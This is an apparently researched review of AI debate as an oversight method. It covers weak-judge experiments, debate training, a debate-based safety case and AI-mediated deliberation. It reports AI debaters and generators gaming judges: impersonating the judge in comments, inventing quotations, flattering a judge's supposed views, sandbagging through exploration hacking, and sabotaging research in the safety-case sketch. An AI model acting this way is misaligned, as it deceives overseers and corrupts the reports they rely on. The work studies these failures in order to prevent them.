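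In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues followed with a test of AI debaters before both human and AI judges. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges were right 76% of the time after hearing debaters optimised for persuasiveness, and 54% of the time without a debate. Guessing would have scored 50%. The human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained debaters to win, which the next section covers.

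These gains may come mostly from finding the right passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Finding the passage is still useful to a supervisor who has an hour to read a thousand pages, but gains of this kind don't show that debate helps a judge who has read every page and can't follow the reasoning.

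Debate also helps less if the judge can't verify what the debaters report. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), only the debaters could see an image, so the judge had to rely on their descriptions. The paper lists as a limitation that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by inventing a description. The 2018 photograph game avoided this problem because players couldn't misreport a pixel.

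Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When there was no text hidden from the judge, debate was no longer clearly better than having the judge answer alone.

### A proposer and a critic

In experiments reported in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako first tested judges that were less capable than the debaters. GPT-5-mini debated before GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B before Qwen3-4B, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate did not meaningfully improve the judges' accuracy over consultancy with either pair.

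They then worked with Goyal on stronger models and harder problems. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. Both can then make further speeches. The weaker model, which sees the problem and the solution throughout, judges whether the solution is correct.

In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than consultancy with assigned answers, because nobody assigns the proposer a wrong answer to defend. In the answer-only condition, the judge sees the problem and the solution but hears no argument.

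The paper covers 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an accompanying post updated in June 2026, adds competition mathematics. The authors dropped several other sets of problems because the models had nearly mastered them or because the official answers were too often wrong. In one programming set, the debates exposed tests that did not match the problem descriptions.

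Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1, because most of the proposers' answers were right and a judge could do well on plain accuracy by approving everything. For approvals, let P be the share of approved answers that are right and R the share of right answers that the judge approves. Then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and rejections. Suppose a judge approves every answer from a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time. The judge is 60.8% accurate, but the F1 for rejections is zero, so the macro-F1 is only 0.378.

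The table gives macro-F1 scores, and its last column gives the gain in plain accuracy. Qwen and gpt-oss are open models from Alibaba and OpenAI, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
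| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
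| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions were gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on code and mathematics.

In the three successful rows for logic and code, the share of wrong answers that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower when they heard a critic, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. A critic can point to a grid that the proposer's rule gets wrong or an input that breaks the program, as Omar did, whereas a consultant gives the judge only reasons to agree.

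Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with hidden stories, objected in a comment that the F1 score might favour debate. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.5, but one who approves 90% at random gets only about 0.4. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score worse even if neither group of judges knew anything. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the score has this property and checked how much it mattered. For the larger Qwen pair on code, guessing judges with the same approval rates would have differed by about 0.01, whereas the real judges differed by 0.14. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is

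J = (share of right answers approved) + (share of wrong answers rejected) − 1.

Guessing scores zero on this measure, however often the judge approves. All five gains remained significant, but the accuracy column better shows how many more verdicts were right.

### What debate adds to a judge working alone

For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate scored 0.155 above consultancy but only 0.049 above the answer-only condition, so about two thirds of its apparent benefit arose because the consultant had made the judge worse. The gpt-oss pair's gain on mathematics disappears when debate is compared with the answer-only condition, and the smaller Qwen judge did better with the answer alone than with a debate. The paper reports that, in the transcripts, consultants had often talked judges into false agreement.

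Debate beat both comparisons by at least 0.14 on logic and, for the larger Qwen pair, on code. These results are the best evidence so far that a second AI system can help a weaker model judge a stronger one. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 0.14 to 0.07, mainly because the consultancy judge improved.

Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, but that figure isn't comparable with its scores as a judge. Solving a puzzle without seeing anyone's answer is a different task from approving or rejecting an answer, which a coin toss would get right half the time. To measure what the debate adds, the judge has to perform the same task with the same materials but without the debate. Carro and colleagues measured their judges' beliefs before the debate for a similar reason.

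### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's own skill at solving the problems did not predict which pairs benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash benefited on puzzles it could rarely solve, but gpt-oss-20B did not benefit on code, although it could solve 59% of the problems itself.

Knowing that a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them also didn't help predict whether debate would help. In all five pairs tested on code and logic, the stronger model solved 60% to 74% of the problems but was right 76% to 91% of the time when it checked a solution. Two of those pairs still gained nothing from debate.

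In the pairs that succeeded, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. The critic had no useful advantage in the two pairs that failed. For gpt-oss on code it did slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it scored only 0.7 points higher out of 100.

The failing judges also treated the critic differently. Elasky and colleagues examined correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges had worked through it in at least 91% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and otherwise tended to summarise what the two sides had said. When the weaker judges did work through the problem, they often made basic arithmetic mistakes. The researchers conclude that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability, which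 varies by type of task.

Five pairs can't establish how much each of these factors matters, especially since the judge checked claims more in the pairs where the critic had an advantage. The authors also set the threshold after seeing which judges had succeeded, so it needs to be tested on new models.

Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic's opinion, since their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they come only from correct verdicts, which exclude the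 cases where a critic misled the judge.

A judge who copies the critic becomes more accurate only if the critic is more accurate than the judge. For example, a judge who is right 70% of the time gains 15 percentage points by copying a critic who is right 85% of the time, and nothing by copying one who is also right 70% of the time.

A judge who can check a critic's objections can benefit from them even if the critic is no more accurate than the judge. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently. They are both wrong in 9% of cases and disagree in 42%. If the judge could always recognise who was right after comparing their reasons, the judge would be right 91% of the time. Debate's supporters hope for this kind of benefit because it doesn't require the judge to trust anybody.

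The experiments were unlikely to show this effect because the judge and the critic always came from the same family of models and so probably shared many blind spots. A critic from another family might notice different errors.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had pairs of AI debaters argue over questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They also found that more capable judges did better. The debaters' overall success stayed the same as they became more capable, as one would expect when both sides improve together. Across four kinds of oversight game, debate gave the best results at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

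### Is one critique still a debate?

The later speeches rarely changed the verdict. For the three successful pairs on code and logic, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. A developer who wants to grade answers this way can ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

This is quite different from the debates in the theorems, such as Kim and Leo's step-by-step exchange over her false total, because a critic that can immediately point to a failing input doesn't need such an exchange. The proposers also had no particular reason to disguise their errors, so the experiments don't show how many rounds a judge would need against a determined liar.

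Michael similarly objected that the procedure "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic may agree with the proposer, and nobody gains by misleading the judge. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial, but replied that they wanted the fairest comparison with a consultant who chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues had used an intermediate version, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it.

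Experiments with a cooperative critic show how much a second opinion helps a weak judge. Supervisors also need to know what happens when the critic argues to win, since they may not be able to tell which kind they have. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) returns to free-form debate, which had proved unreliable with the physics puzzles.

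### Questions with no answer key

All these experiments score the judge against a known answer and count a debater as honest if it defends that answer. But a debater that sincerely believes a false answer isn't lying when it defends it, and may argue as well as its opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether AI models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe.

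They used moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) believed, they asked each model every question five times and then asked it again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. Every model debated every other, and in one format each argued both sides of every question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

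All four models had higher Elo ratings, a measure of strength used in chess, when they defended their own beliefs. As consultants, they also persuaded the judge more often when they believed what they were saying. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Another explanation is the judge's tendency to favour the same side of a question no matter who argued for it. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it chose the same side in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on each question. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own beliefs probably played a substantial part. Suppose that all four debaters and the judge believe it is wrong to break a promise in some situation, and the judge sides with that view 85% of the time whatever anyone says. A model defending its own belief will then win 85% of its debates on that question, even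 if it argues no better than its opponent. Swapping sides shows which model is more persuasive overall, but it doesn't remove this effect when the models share a belief with the judge.

The ratings of individual arguments make the judge's beliefs a more likely explanation. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side the debater believed. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and attack the other side more. So the debaters won more often with arguments that a separate judge considered worse.

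Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and can lead to longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this applies to AI systems. Perhaps the models argued more thoroughly for the less popular side because it needed more defending. Researchers could separate the effect of belief from that of the judge's preferences by choosing questions on which the two debaters disagree and comparing judges who lean each way. If sincerity makes a model more persuasive, each debater should do better when arguing for the side it believes, even before a judge who leans towards the other side.

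The models also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers asked a model to choose a side and told it that the judge held the opposite view from its own. The models often switched to the judge's supposed side, but they rarely abandoned their own position when told nothing about the judge. The actual judge was instructed to be objective and did not adopt the view described to the models. When the question is a moral one, such a switch shows only that the debater has chosen the side it expects the judge to like. An experimenter would need questions with an answer key to count how often switching leads a debater to defend a falsehood.

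## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates

Most of the AI debaters described so far were existing models instructed to argue, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts. Training gives a model many thousands of attempts to learn what the judge will accept, so a protocol that works well in a single debate may still fail under training.

Early evidence was encouraging. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judges, the judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of Arnesen's co-authors said that no other protocol they tested made judges significantly more accurate as the debater grew stronger. But the researchers assigned the answers that the models defended, and about half were false, so the experiment couldn't show whether training leads a model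 to choose better answers itself.

### The training loop

A team at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one step of training goes as follows:

1. The generator, Alice, reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic, Bob, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
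4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the better-rewarded ones become more likely.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and both can reason privately before they write. The judge does not change during training. The comparison condition omits Bob, so the judge votes on Alice's solution alone. Researchers call this single-player method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and use it for tasks without an answer key.

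### How training finds a judge's rare errors

Suppose a model always gets a certain type of problem wrong. The judge rejects 99% of its wrong answers but accepts the 1% that have a particular style. Anyone who tested the judge on a sample of these answers would conclude that it was excellent. Now suppose each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses the style the judge accepts. After seven rounds, 56% of its answers have that style, and after ten rounds 91% do. The judge has not changed, but its accuracy on these problems has fallen from 99% to 9%.

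Training also rewards right answers, so a model that can easily learn to solve the problems may do that instead. The danger is greatest when persuading the judge is easier than solving the problem.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the gap was much smaller when the model could reason. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before judging the model's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. But this remedy requires a judge that can solve the problems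 itself, and a supervisor of more capable systems may be unable to do that.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against frozen judges in 12 pairings, also without a critic. The judges accepted more answers over time in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The table shows what happened to the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, with three judges from the same family:

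| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Answers right, start and step 150 | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% | 19 |
| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% | 26 |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% | 192 |

A judge is half fooled when its rate of accepting wrong answers has risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. The figure of 192 is partly extrapolated, because three of the four runs ended before reaching that point.

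Wang had planned two comparisons to test whether a judge takes longer to be fooled when its ability exceeds the model's by more. In both, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How badly a judge was eventually fooled depended more on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on its lead. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised.

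### The DeepMind results

The DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team used an answer key only to measure progress, except in a third condition where the key replaced the judge.

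They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FN the right ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.73. If Alice then learns to disguise her errors so that the judge rejects only five of the wrong solutions, the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, but its MCC falls further, from 0.73 to 0.19. The team counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

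Without a critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while her reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell. Alice learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the MCC held up for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the key. Debate's two-point gain over the judge alone is small. The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this figure was too high because the calculation treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

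The lasting accuracy matters more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. But part of this benefit may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she may have had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

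Debate also helped a weaker judge, which the team prevented from reasoning and limited to a response of fewer than 50 words. A critique kept this judge reliable for longer, and adding a rebuttal from Alice helped further, making Alice almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and one critique. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In early runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in the main experiment. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

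A word limit also restricts honest criticism, because Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't have solved the problem itself. Even with the limit, he used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. With the weakened judge, he often invented quotations from Alice. An instruction to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

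The team accepts some of this because developers keep only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. But a critic who wins with false objections can teach Alice the wrong lesson if the judge penalises right and wrong solutions equally.

Alice can still improve if wrong solutions are penalized more than right ones. Suppose that after harsh critiques the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but Alice's average reward is four times as high when she is right.

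This may help explain the result of Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind team contrasts with its own. Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. Their model could already solve nearly all the problems before training, and the DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so bluffing probably becomes a better way to win. But DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when it could write at length, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

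### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) simulated training without changing any model. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They then calculated what would happen if Alice drew several solutions and used the one the judge liked best, and Bob likewise drew several critiques and used the most damaging one. Drawing more samples represented more training.

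When Alice's solutions to coding problems went straight to the judge, drawing more of them raised her win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this. Selecting the critique that hurt Alice most made no measurable difference on any of the three task types. A rebuttal raised accuracy on code and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving Alice more time to think worked better than debate.

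The DeepMind team reached a different conclusion about the critic. In its preliminary runs, debates with an untrained critic did no better than training without one, so the team considers it essential to train both players together. The table compares the three experiments:

| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | About two thirds of problems solved | Problems nearly mastered | Mostly questions the model solved less than 60% of the time |
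| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | 28 questions on code, proofs and puzzles |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with short reasoning | Selection among samples |
| Effect on answers | Slightly better, and lasting | Better | Better with a critic on most tasks |
| Effect of optimising the critic | Necessary, but it hacks the judge unless limited | It hacks the judge | None detectable |

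The difference in method probably matters most. Selecting among samples finds the best available answer to one question, whereas training can develop a trick that works on every question. An untrained critic may be effective against selection but become one more fixed target to exploit during training. Gould and colleagues also used a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, and too few questions to detect a small benefit from a better critic. Their result is a reason to include an untrained critic as a comparison in future training runs, but it doesn't show that training the critic is useless.

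### A safety case based on debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main danger the paper considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

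The argument has four claims: training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible, an agent that debates this well is almost always correct, its error rate stays low in use, and the remaining errors can't cause serious harm. The table splits each claim into premises and shows what evidence the training experiments provide on them.

| Claim | Premise | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
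| 1 | Nearly optimal debaters can exist with realistic computing power | Untested |
| 1 | Training settles on stable strategies | Some support |
| 1 | These are the best strategies, and the model isn't holding back | Weakened |
| 2 | A debate gives the same result as examining every possible argument | Untested |
| 2 | The judge has no serious systematic errors | Weakened |
| 2 | Small errors of judgement don't change the result | Untested |
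| 3 | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Slight support |
| 4 | The agent can't do serious harm with few errors | Untested |

To test the first claim, the DeepMind team matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training. After about 40% of the training, later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones, so the players had more or less settled, though they may not have found the best strategies. In a separate test, the team used the answer key to train Bob. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Training on the prover-estimator protocol has so far failed to teach small models any useful strategy.

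A model might also deliberately avoid good arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. When the DeepMind team instructed Alice to give wrong answers, the rewards soon overrode the instruction, but this is a weak test because Alice had no goal of its own to protect. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found initial evidence that training corrects deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges are weaker or debates are longer.

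The second claim depends heavily on the judge. In the safety case, an AI model imitates human judges, so both the people and the imitation must be free of serious systematic error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. But models learn to exploit systematic errors, as the experiments with frozen judges show, and people make these errors too, partly because rhetoric can sway them. In the DeepMind experiment, a debater's critique reduced the damage but also gave Bob a chance to exploit the judge. The 74.7% accuracy is weak evidence of how often a debate-trained model would deceive anyone, because even training on the answer key reached only 77.3%.

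Competition mathematics also differs from the research questions that the safety case covers, which often have no answer key. The DeepMind team suggests using a stronger AI judge instead. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge partly because they had learned to produce adversarial outputs, which also did well on a widely used benchmark. Apparent success on questions without an answer key might therefore be another case of judge hacking.

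To support the third claim, the company would keep training the agent while using it. DeepMind's model got worse with more training when it had no critic, but its accuracy stayed stable under debate, which is mildly encouraging. However, the model's problems were all of the same type, whereas a research agent would face new types.

The fourth claim is about the agent's surroundings. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are wrong, it takes ten wrong actions on average. Buhl and colleagues assume these do as much harm as possible, so their case requires that sabotage would take clearly more than ten. As a further check, the company would hold several debates about the final paper and use it only if it passed them all. If a false paper had an even chance of passing each debate independently, fewer than one in 1,000 would pass ten. But a paper that exploits an error the judge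 always makes would pass every time.

Buhl and colleagues work out this part of the argument only for false papers, and leave malicious code and the agent's escape for separate arguments. They don't claim that their argument is strong with current techniques, and offer it mainly as a way to identify the missing evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life. Attention to these hazards is a central purpose of safety cases in established industries.

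## AI systems that mediate or simulate group deliberation

Language models also take part in discussions that have no judge, so nobody can win by exploiting one. The models can mediate between group members, argue with one person at a time, or discuss a question with each other. Researchers still have to decide what counts as success, and they often choose agreement or persuasion.

### The Habermas Machine

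The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talked to each other directly. For each question, they spent about 15 minutes on this procedure:

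1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes a range of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system uses the result to choose which statements to show.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
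6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system then writes and selects revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The first model might write 32 candidate statements, many of them similar, so the voting rule keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay from 2026, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did most to produce statements that people endorsed.

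In 75 groups, one extra person acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. They wrote shorter statements, though people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after a correction for length.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. After mediation, the score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in every fifth group. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each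 other's opinions. But groups also seemed to converge in the rounds that a human mediator won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

None of these figures shows that a group came closer to the truth. Many of the questions are about values and have no established correct answer, and the machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, but without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% in the assembly, but the data cannot show whether that was progress.

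Suppose five councillors use the machine to discuss the bypass, which would take most of the traffic out of the centre. Only Gita has studied the traffic counts, and the other four think the bypass would make little difference. A statement that it would hardly help comes first in four of the five predicted rankings, so that statement wins. Gita can object in her critique, and the revised statement will probably reflect her objection. In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But her colleagues also vote on the revision, and they can endorse "Some of us find the traffic counts promising" without changing their minds, so it may beat a plain statement of what the counts show.

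### Critics and follow-up studies

Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine puts too much weight on agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. The privacy helps truth-tracking by preventing a forceful speaker from swaying the others before they have written down what they think, but it also prevents Gita's colleagues from asking her how she counted the cars.

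Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) uses Habermas's own theory to criticise the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument: Habermas did not hold that deliberation should aim at consensus, and optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. The machine's designers offer a partial answer in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which suggests that a group statement could instead set out what members agree and disagree about, as a proposal for further discussion. Such a statement would suit a search for truth better than a compromise, because it would keep Gita's disagreement on record.

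With an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time, but a representative that misunderstands someone's opinion could misstate it throughout the discussion.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI only to prepare people for a discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. In some groups, each member first spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about what they thought, what they knew or merely assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. All the groups then discussed a policy in a text chat.

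The groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than those that had watched the video. A typical chatbot group would therefore outscore about 62% of the video groups. The index measures justification, respect and efforts to build consensus, so a group can score well by politely justifying a false claim. The AI model Gemma both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of talk the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another model and, for 108 messages, with human judgements, and found them consistent.

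Differences in status can also discourage people from disagreeing. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, in which three seniors held the majority view and one junior disagreed. When an AI system added counterarguments of its own, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it instead paraphrased the juniors' private messages to hide who had written them, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. The Habermas Machine could have the same problem, since every objection reaches the group through it.

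Researchers could test whether mediation tracks the truth by giving groups factual questions with known answers and showing the decisive evidence to only one member. They could then measure how often that evidence reaches the final statement and whether the other members' answers improve. A mediator built to pass this test would probably need to check sources and keep a well-supported objection in the statement even if fewer members would then vote for it.

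### AI systems that argue with one person

An AI system can also try to change what people think, rather than reflect it as a mediator does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, randomly assigned people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss either that theory or an unrelated topic with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered with evidence tailored to each person's theory. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

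In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had not applied their screening criteria consistently. They posted corrected data in September 2026, and the main analyses, which now cover 2,044 believers, still show that belief fell by about 20%. The effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief also fell when people thought they were talking to a human.

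In these experiments the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so they can't show whether the truth has an advantage. In the later experiments with people who were unsure about a theory, Costello and colleagues therefore chose at random which side the AI model GPT-4o would take. Fact-checking rated about 91% of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's checkable claims that were clearly false:

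| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5%, 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8%, 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9%, 4.0% |

In the first two rows, the side that was usually false did about as well as the side that was usually true. A single instruction to be accurate gave the usually true side a clear advantage. But it did not remove the misleading effect, perhaps because a speaker can argue for a falsehood using carefully chosen facts. The instruction also offers no protection against someone who deliberately leaves it out.

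*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes conversational AI models persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults, and compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations.

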